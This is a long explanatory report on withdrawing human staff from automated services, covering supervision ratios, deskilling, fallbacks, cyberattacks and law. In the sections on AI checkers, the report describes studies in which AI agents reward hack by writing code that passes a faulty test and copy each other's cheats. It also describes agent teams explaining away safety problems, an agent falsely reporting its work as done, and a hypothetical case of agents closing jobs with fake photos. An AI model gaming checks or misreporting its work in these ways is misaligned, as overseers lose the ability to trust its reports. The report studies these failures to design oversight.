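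That briefing adds work at a bad time. Pilots in a simulator reported difficulty working as a crew again after an interrupted rest. Many also found a fixed recovery period unrealistic, especially when the captain was resting. The tests did not show that grogginess harmed the crew's performance, but they were small and could easily have missed such an effect.

Manufacturers did not give Rutten and colleagues details of the cockpit systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the study can't rule out that future cockpits will be good enough. EASA has since shifted its rulemaking to "smart cockpits" that reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. Airlines would first use them with two pilots, and the agency would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit.

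### Trucks and ships

Driverless trucks have begun commercial work on a few routes. In spring 2025, Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still drove.

American rules require the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning triangles on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. This requirement held the industry up for years. In October 2025, regulators granted Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. People still have to fuel driverless trucks and change burst tyres.

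Crewless cargo ships are further behind. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric container ship built to sail by itself, entered service in 2022 with a crew on board. The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships for 2026 and a mandatory one for 2032. Steering across open water is comparatively easy, but a crew also fights fires and repairs engines, sometimes days from the nearest port. Short coastal routes with tugs and mechanics nearby are therefore a more realistic start than ocean crossings.

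### A test for removing crew

Before an operator removes a driver, attendant or pilot, it should go through each of that person's duties. It must do each one another way, drop it and give reasons, or keep somebody to do it. If it hands a duty to a machine or to remote staff, it also needs to know how long the replacement takes to do it and how often it fails.

Robotaxi companies have not yet passed this test for sleeping passengers, because in practice they leave the job of checking on them to the ambulance service. They could send their own roadside staff instead when the cabin camera shows that a passenger is breathing normally. On an airliner, the second pilot should stay, because nobody has yet shown that anything else can replace that pilot's cross-checks.

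Suppose a metro line has 30 stations and 24 trains in service, each with an attendant. Door sensors and platform doors take over the attendants' work at the doors, and the operator drops ticket checks because the stations have gates. Someone must still lead passengers out of a stalled train, so the operator posts one person at every third station, and these ten people replace the 24 attendants. If one train stalls, someone can reach it within perhaps ten minutes. If a power failure stops all 24 trains between stations, 14 will have nobody at first. To prepare for that, the operator must either keep more staff or fit each train with a battery that can take it to the next platform.

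## Supervising many machines with few people

When machines take over a job, one person often supervises many of them and must step in if one fails. Whether this works depends on how well people can deal with a problem they haven't been following, and on how many machines need help at the same time.

### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate whatever they can, which usually leaves operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Bainbridge wrote mainly about factories that run continuous processes, such as chemical plants.

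Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and must take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

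Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person could, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

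Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and did not run an experiment to test the whole argument. But researchers can test its prediction that automation causes de-skilling.

### Do people lose their skills?

Some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they work with automation comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had almost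 28 years of experience on average, so they had already learned to find adenomas without the program.

The study was observational, and the clinics' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without AI.

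Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the program switched on, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the program should have made up for the loss. The difference could be due to chance, but the patients or the workload may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

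| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When researchers measured it | While doctors used AI on other days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |

The rise among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, because the three with the lowest initial detection rates did few of the later examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may make doctors less attentive while they use it regularly, and that the effect fades once they stop using it. AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results from doctors who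 had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

The AI only helped these doctors look for growths, and they still guided the camera and removed the growths themselves. A dispatcher whose software does the whole job would get much less practice, so the Norwegian result is weak evidence that the dispatcher's skills would survive.

### Too much trust and too many alarms

People can rely too much on a machine well before they lose any skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked growths. In another, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. Neither experiment measured harm to patients.

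Supervisors can also step in too soon. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot remotely. Novices tended to intervene as soon as it stalled or met an obstacle, while experienced operators gave it time to recover. Human help improved the result in three of the four scenarios, but the robot did better alone in the other.

Alarms are meant to spare people from constant watching, but a serious fault can set off too many at once. According to the Health and Safety Executive's investigation of a 1994 refinery explosion in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast. At 30 seconds per alarm, one person would have needed more than two hours to consider them all.

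Software can reduce operators' workload by grouping alarms that have the same cause. If a transformer fails and 40 substations report low voltage, the screen could show the transformer failure first and the 40 reports as one item. The operator should still be able to open the full list, because one of the 40 might have a separate fault.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a formula for the largest number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage:

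machines per supervisor = (time a machine runs alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

If a vehicle runs for 58 minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can help 29 others while it runs alone. One person can therefore supervise at most 30 vehicles.

The time per intervention includes the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation. If that adds a minute, the limit falls from 30 machines to 20. A stricter performance standard also lowers the limit, because it shortens the time a machine can run alone.

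*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that the two most common versions of this formula overestimate how many robots people actually manage. One reason is that supervisors don't know exactly how long a robot can run without help. A supervisor who checks each vehicle after 28 minutes, when it could have run for 58, can manage only 15 vehicles. If the supervisor instead overestimates a vehicle's abilities, it is left waiting for help.

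One person may be able to supervise fewer machines when the fleet is mixed. Crandall and colleagues require that each robot can run alone long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. If a combine can be left for only 10 minutes and each other machine needs 2 minutes of attention, the supervisor can handle at most five others, even if those five could run alone for an hour.

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each need 2 minutes of help an hour would keep 100 supervisors constantly busy. With 150 supervisors, each would be busy two-thirds of the time. Keeping 150 people on duty day and night takes about 630 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

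Sharing all the vehicles among these supervisors is more efficient than assigning 20 to each. If one person looks after 15 vehicles that call for help at random, nearly half the calls come while that person is already helping another vehicle. If 110 people shared 3,000 vehicles, only about one call in five would have to wait, typically for about 12 seconds. But they would be busy for more than 90 percent of their shift, with little time for breaks or difficult cases.

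A large pool of supervisors doesn't help much when many vehicles stop for the same reason. If 1,000 stop at once and each needs 2 minutes of help, 150 supervisors need about 13 minutes to help them all. If the other 2,000 vehicles keep calling at their usual rate, they occupy 67 supervisors, and the longest wait rises to about 24 minutes. An unfamiliar problem would probably also take longer than 2 minutes per vehicle. An operator should therefore base the number of supervisors on how long a stopped machine can safely wait, as well as on how busy supervisors are on an ordinary day.

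### Approving, watching or reviewing

A supervisor can approve each of a machine's actions in advance, watch the machine and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. The right choice depends mainly on how quickly the machine must act and whether anyone can undo the action.

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Must happen within seconds | Let the machine act and review it afterwards, as when a breaker recloses after a lightning strike | Let the machine act only within limits that engineers have tested, as when a driverless car swerves to avoid a child |
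| Can wait for minutes or longer | Watch and stop if necessary, or review a sample, as when software changes an irrigation plan | Require approval, as when a hospital program proposes a new drug |

Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the plant.

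Human approval works best when it isn't required too often. If an agent proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour shift, one person working without breaks has 72 seconds to review each. When almost every proposal is correct, that person may stop reading them closely. If only 20 of the actions can't be undone, requiring approval for those alone allows 24 minutes for each.

A person watching a machine can prevent harm only if there is enough time to notice a problem and stop it. Suppose a robot is filling a tank that will overflow in 10 minutes. A supervisor who checks every 5 minutes and needs 2 minutes to stop the pump can prevent a spill, but one who checks every 15 minutes may not. Reviewing the robot's work afterwards can't prevent the first accident, but it can prevent similar ones.

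Sharma and Pursiainen apply similar reasoning to critical infrastructure. They would let machines run steady operations and predict maintenance needs while a person watches. They would require a person's approval before machines restore or reconfigure a service, because a mistake could cause major harm. They would allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

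Requiring a dispatcher to approve every restoration would prolong some outages. A self-healing network can reconnect 1,500 customers in about a minute, so waiting five minutes for approval would add 125 customer-hours of outage. A utility could instead approve the switching rules in advance and require a dispatcher's approval for anything the rules don't cover. It should also require approval before software energises a line that a crew may be repairing.

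The European Union's AI Act will also require human oversight of many such systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach is poorly suited to agents that work largely by themselves.

### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need enough time to understand a problem before they have to act. Bainbridge argues that if a process can't safely continue for several minutes without control, an operator can respond quickly enough only with actions practised until they are automatic. The machine should therefore put itself in a stable state, if it can, before it alerts them.

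Operators also need information that the automation may hide. For example, if a water pipe leaks slowly, a controller can keep the pressure normal by making the pump work harder. The operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its limit and the pressure suddenly drops. The display should show both the pressure and how hard the pump is working.

Information is of little use to a supervisor who lacks the authority to act on it, as the Nevada nurse who questioned a sepsis alert found. Supervisors should be able to stop a machine without asking a manager first, and should not lose pay or promotion for stopping it over a reasonable concern.

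Bainbridge suggests keeping operators in practice by letting them control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that is impractical, by training them on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of diagnosing faults. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

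The Polish result suggests that regular manual work may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, yet detected fewer adenomas in them than before, though AI may not have caused the drop. An employer should therefore measure how well people do the job unaided and tell them the results.

Finally, supervisors need logs that show what an AI system did and what information it used. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, auditors need to be able to trace an agent's use of tools, see which version of its rules applied and detect any tampering with the records. For an agent that switches power lines, the log should contain:

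- the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions
- each document and meter reading the agent used, and how old it was
- each tool the agent used, and the result
- the command it sent, and the position of the switch afterwards, as measured by a separate sensor
- the name of anyone who approved, changed or stopped the action

The separate sensor matters because an agent can be wrong about its own work, like the model that marked a smart plug as online and then treated its own message as proof. An agent's written explanation can also leave out the real reason for a decision. Software can make tampering visible by giving each log entry a code calculated from that entry and the one before it. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match.

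Many utilities may be far from this standard. One expert said that most of them could not work out what an AI system had read and done, or why (Wilden 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*), though this is one person's judgement. New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' increasing use of AI (Walton 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The problem extends beyond utilities, as three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the accounts that their AI agents and tools use (Geller 2026, *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl*).

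### AI systems that check other AI systems

A person can't review everything that hundreds of agents do, so operators may want other AI systems to check the agents' work. This helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 job in 100, and a checker misses 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, an error gets through in 1 job in 1,000. If the checker instead misses all of one half of the agent's errors, perhaps because both use the same model, and 10 percent of the other half, an error gets through in about 1 job in 180. A runtime monitor is therefore a better check on a plan to switch power lines than a second copy of the same language model.

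Teams of agents can also be less careful than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers using the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

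Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents had to either exceed the budget or miss patients who would die.

Teams of AI agents tended to miss more sepsis patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so an operator can't predict how safely a team will behave from the model's results as a single agent or from a different task.

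Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for dangerous results. When they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but if every agent does so, none takes responsibility for the whole program.

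Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it. A utility could similarly make one agent responsible for checking an entire maintenance plan against the N-1 criterion, give it the power to block the plan, and have it report to a named engineer.

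Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that gave the answer the test expected.

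When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. The share rose to 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A likely reason is that they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

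Warning agents early and replacing them worked better. When one agent cheated and nobody warned the others, 61 of 80 cheated too. After one warning from an honest agent, only 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite being warned. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem. When new agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had never seen a cheat.

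Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so an operator should test its chosen model in the team where it will work. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often cheating would start in a working utility.

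A utility might require its agents to attach a photograph to close an inspection job, but use a system that accepts any photograph. If one agent closes a job with last year's picture, and other agents can see and copy this, the supervisor's screen will soon show hundreds of completed inspections that never took place. An honest agent might report the flaw, but the utility still needs someone to read the report, correct the check and order the inspections again.

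## Preparing for blackouts, cyberattacks and failed automation

A blackout or cyberattack can disable an automated service and cut off its supervisors at the same time. People then have to keep the service going with whatever equipment and staff remain available, so its operator needs to know in advance what those would be.

### Mapping what a service depends on

An operator can start by listing what a service needs from outside, then asking how long it could run safely without each item. For an imaginary district, the answers might look like this. An asterisk marks anything several services get from the same provider.

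| Dependency | Grid control | Farm | Hospital | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains electricity* | 24 hours | 12 hours | 72 hours | 6 hours |
| Public mobile network* | Weeks | 12 hours | 24 hours | Minutes |
| Satellite positioning* | Days | Days | Weeks | Hours |
| Cloud services (a supplier's remote computers) | Days | Days | 4 hours | Minutes |
| Support from software suppliers* | Weeks | Weeks | Weeks | Days |
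| Staff who can reach the site | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The times are often overestimates because the systems in the table depend on each other. If phone masts have four hours of battery power, a blackout stops the taxis after about four hours, not six. The hospital may have counted on a fuel delivery to reach 72 hours, but the delivery company needs phones, fuel pumps and passable roads. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and information technology as hubs through which failures spread to other infrastructure.

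Some dependencies appear only during recovery. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* mentions recovery procedures that rely on licensing servers. A utility could have a perfect backup of its control software and still find that the software won't start until it contacts the supplier's licensing server.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants operators to plan for phones, internet and suppliers all being unreliable, and to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. The hospital's four hours without cloud services would fall far short of that standard.

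### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes this as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power cuts. The attackers had stolen passwords and used the companies' own control software to open breakers at more than 50 substations. At one company, operators saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

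The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand, which restored power within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely.

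With fewer engineers, the power cut would have lasted longer. If each substation took a crew an hour and a half, including the drive, 13 crews could restore 50 substations in six hours, but five crews would need 15.

The months of manual work could be an even bigger problem for a company that had cut its staff. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations day and night takes 210 full-time staff. Fewer people could cover the sites by driving between them, but customers would wait longer whenever a breaker needed switching.

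### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Its software runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed entire computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed.

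Hospitals postponed operations and lost access to patient records. Airlines couldn't check in passengers or assign crews, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A dependency map that left out software suppliers would have shown little connection between a hospital and an airline.

Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that could no longer start properly. Technicians had to start many of them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which might be on a server that had crashed too.

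Suppose a hospital has 5,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair. The repairs would take 1,250 hours of work. Fifty technicians working in relays would finish in 25 hours, but ten would need more than five days, even without rest. Meanwhile, nurses and doctors would have to keep records on paper, and a ward with just enough staff for computerised work would fall behind.

### San Francisco, December 2025

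On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of these requests built up.

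A queue like this can grow quickly even if requests arrive only slightly faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute, and 90 requests arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost nine minutes to reach an assistant. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

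At least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut, according to SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's transport planning agency. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

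Police directed traffic by hand while the electricity company restored power. Waymo suspended its service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, someone had to retrieve 62 cars. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved most of them, and emergency workers moved two. With fewer roadside staff, police and firefighters would have had to move more.

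The lack of drivers also made a difference, because taxi drivers stuck in the same traffic could each have decided when to cross a junction without waiting for an assistant. Waymo has since updated its cars to handle dark signals more decisively. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it couldn't say how many extra people it had hired. The update should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could raise thousands of questions that the update doesn't cover.

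### Designing a fallback

If a machine has a safe state, the simplest fallback is to enter that state and stay there. A tractor, for example, can stop in its field. A driverless taxi can stop safely only in the right place, so its fallback should be to park out of traffic, and it needs to set off for a parking space before it becomes stuck.

Other services can't stop without causing harm, so they need a way to run at a reduced level. A ventilator can run on its battery, and when that runs out, staff can squeeze a bag by hand to push air into the patient's lungs. If ten patients need this and the night shift has six people, four more must arrive before the batteries run out. If a grid's equipment can't be repaired quickly, E-ISAC and SANS suggest running separate islands that operators can restore in a reasonable time.

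| | First response | If that isn't enough | Keep on site | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tractor | Stop, shut off the sprayer | Tow it away | Emergency stop button | Mechanic by the next day |
| Driverless taxi | Park out of traffic | Drive or tow it away | Controls that police can use | Roadside staff within 30 minutes |
| Ventilator | Switch to battery | Squeeze a bag by hand | Bag and oxygen cylinder at each bed | One person per patient within a minute |
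| Substation | Leave switches as they are, keep relays working | Work switches by hand | Paper diagrams, keys, charged batteries | Crew within two hours |

An AI controller also needs a rule for when to give up control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, advises operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the service returns to a non-AI system. The agencies expect this backup to be conventional automation or manual control.

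*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar safe mode for when an AI system's output falls outside normal limits or its confidence is low. It also describes separate "watchdog" programs that raise an alert if the AI receives bad data or takes too long to process it. The paper compares the handover to an autopilot returning control to the pilots. But a sudden handover is dangerous if staff have lost their manual skills, so conventional automation should usually take over first to give them time to prepare.

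Manual controls are useful only if they don't depend on the system that has failed. If a breaker's touchscreen and the AI rely on the same server, staff need a handle to operate the breaker when that server fails. Staff also need an independent way to check the machine. CISA suggests training them to use voltage readings, vibration or temperature sensors, and their own senses.

### Drills and pass marks

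A hospital and the grid company that supplies it could start with this schedule. The intervals and most of the pass marks are illustrative, but the 30-second limit comes from a California law. From July 2026, the law requires driverless car companies to connect emergency workers to a person within that time.

| How often | Drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Run the backup generator for half an hour with the hospital's real load | It takes over within 10 seconds |
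| Monthly | Call off-duty staff at a random hour | Within 15 minutes, enough say they can come to fill every emergency post |
| Every 3 months | Run one ward on paper and one substation by hand for a full shift | No missed doses or wrong switching steps |
| Every 6 months | Rebuild a control computer from backups, without the internet | It works within 4 hours |
| Yearly | Cut the control network off from all others for 24 hours | The service meets its targets for reduced operation |
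| Yearly | Rehearse a citywide power cut with emergency services and no mobile phones | Each emergency call reaches a person within 30 seconds |

Some drills should take place at night, with whoever is on shift. If the best engineer always leads the exercise, a pass shows little about how the crew would manage when that engineer is away. One drill should follow CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) and assume that attackers are using the control system to undermine safe operation. For example, the screen might show a breaker as open when it is closed, and the crew would pass only if they tested the line before touching it.

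Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A generator that starts in all 12 monthly tests could still fail about one start in five. Showing that it probably fails less than one start in 20 would take 60 successful starts in a row, or five years of monthly tests. A failed drill is more informative, and an operator that fails one should bring back staff until it passes again.

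### Defending automated systems

The attackers who targeted Ukraine's power companies first broke into the office networks, probably through deceptive emails, and then crossed into the networks that controlled the breakers. Separating the two kinds of network makes that crossing harder. Some AI systems, such as those that predict equipment failures, need data from the control network but don't need to send anything back. CISA recommends sending such data out through a one-way link, so that an attacker who takes over the AI can't use the link to reach the control network.

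In an emergency, an operator can disconnect its control network completely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) considers physical isolation the most effective protection for vital systems, but warns that staff will likely have to run some processes manually. A company that has cut too many staff may therefore be unable to use it. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* adds that many utilities can't feasibly isolate every site completely, and that isolated systems miss security updates.

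Isolation also affects where an AI system should run. A controller on a supplier's cloud stops working when the operator cuts the connection, while one inside the substation can continue. Stewart and colleagues consider the public cloud suitable where a failure would do little harm, and favour on-site equipment for more critical uses. On-site equipment has less computing power, so it may have to run a smaller model.

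Limited permissions reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen password or a hijacked AI agent. In an example from E-ISAC and SANS, one workstation can operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones. An intruder at either could black out only half the area. An AI agent should have similar limits and its own login, so that staff can tell its commands from a person's and cut off its access without locking anyone else out.

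In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. It also concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Models have improved since then, but an attacker can still feed false data to a better model, so there is still a case for independent safety controls even if the model rarely makes mistakes by itself.

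Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of an attack highest for AI that controls the grid by itself and lowest for AI that predicts maintenance needs. They also rated the consequences of not using AI to detect faults as high, because people may not keep up when many faults happen at once. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they support using AI to find faults while restricting its power to operate equipment.

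Using different suppliers limits how much one bad update can disable. A hospital could run its emergency department's computers on different security software from the rest, so that a fault like CrowdStrike's would leave one group working. This costs more and requires staff who know both products. The separation helps only if the two products don't share a component or cloud provider.

### Updating software quickly but safely

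Staged updates offer similar protection at a lower cost. An operator with 1,000 controllers could update 10, wait a day, update another 100, wait again and then update the rest. A fault that crashes every machine would stop 10 instead of 1,000. A fault that crashes only one machine in 200 would probably not appear among the first 10, so the operator also needs a quick way to return to the old version.

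Delaying an update is riskier when attackers already know about the flaw it fixes, and AI is helping people find flaws faster. Suppose security researchers use AI to audit a programming language used by many websites, including a utility's, and find a critical flaw. The language's developers then prepare an emergency fix.

If news of the flaw leaks before the fix is ready, organisations may have to limit access to their websites while they wait. Even if the researchers found the flaw first, every organisation that uses the language must install the fix before attackers, who can also use AI, work out how to exploit the flaw.

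Such a flaw would be more likely to expose the utility's customer pages than its breakers. With separate networks, the utility could update the website within hours and still test updates to its control system in stages. If the networks were connected, it would have to either leave a path to the breakers open or install a barely tested update everywhere. Utilities will also have more updates to install as flaws are discovered faster, and someone has to test each one and be ready to reverse it.

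### What standby staff are worth

Standby crews and spare equipment can look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong. An operator can compare their cost with the loss they would prevent on average:

yearly benefit = chance of a serious failure each year × hours of outage avoided × loss per hour

Suppose a grid company spends $480,000 a year on four extra technicians and $120,000 a year on spare equipment, or $600,000 in total. A serious failure of the automation cuts off 30,000 customers, who lose an average of $5 an hour each, or $150,000 an hour in total. The extra staff and equipment shorten the outage from 48 hours to 12, which saves $5.4 million per failure.

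| Serious failures | Average yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | $1,080,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 gain |
| Once in 10 years | $540,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 loss |
| Once in 20 years | $270,000 | $600,000 | $330,000 loss |

The standby arrangement pays for itself if such failures happen at least once every nine years. Few operators can estimate the frequency of rare failures that precisely, so they should try several values, as the table does. The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries, which could justify the spending even if failures were much rarer.

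If the technicians also do inspections and training worth $240,000 a year, the net cost falls to $360,000, and the arrangement breaks even at one failure every 15 years. Two companies could also share the crew and halve the cost to each, but one would have to wait if the same storm or software fault hit both.

The company may decide differently from its customers because it doesn't bear the whole loss. If it compensates customers for only a tenth of their losses and failures come once in 10 years, the crew and spares are worth just $54,000 a year to it. Even if failures came once in five years, the company would save money by cutting the crew and spares, but its customers would lose far more than it saved.

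## Settling law, liability and the consent of staff and the public

An operator with capable machines and a tested fallback may still not be allowed to withdraw its staff, because many laws require a qualified person to do the job. The operator also needs to know who will pay if the automation hurts someone, and it depends on the cooperation of employees, who could strike, and customers, who could complain to politicians.

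### Rules that require a person

| Rule | Who can change it | Evidence they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Only people certified by NERC may staff the real-time control desks of North America's main grid operators | NERC, whose industry members vote on standards. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must also approve them | A technical case that the grid would stay reliable |
| A nurse on a general ward in California may have at most five patients | The state legislature, and the health department that sets the numbers | No fixed test |
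| Only a licensed professional may prescribe | In the US, mainly state legislatures. Utah can also suspend rules for a pilot | In Utah, agreement with doctors in a staged trial |
| A large airliner needs two pilots | Aviation regulators such as the FAA and EASA | Proof that a smaller crew would be at least as safe |
| A cargo ship must carry the crew listed in its safe manning document | The country where the ship is registered | The owner's case that the crew can keep watch and handle emergencies |

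Aviation and shipping authorities ask whether the service would stay safe, so better machines could eventually satisfy them. A nurse ratio only sets the number of nurses per patient. If a robot took over half of a Californian nurse's work, the hospital would still need one nurse for every five patients until the state changed the rule. Supporters of ratios see this rigidity as an advantage, because anyone can check a number and a hospital can't argue on a busy night that fewer nurses would be enough.

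A rule can also prevent companies from collecting the evidence they need to get it changed. Winegrape growers made this complaint about California's tractor rule. Utah avoids the problem by suspending its rules for one company at a time, in stages. A grid regulator could let software run one small region at night while certified operators stayed at their desks.

Oregon, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that bars AI systems from using the title of nurse, though the law does not restrict what those systems may do.

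### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses. The listed uses include road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, but not farming.

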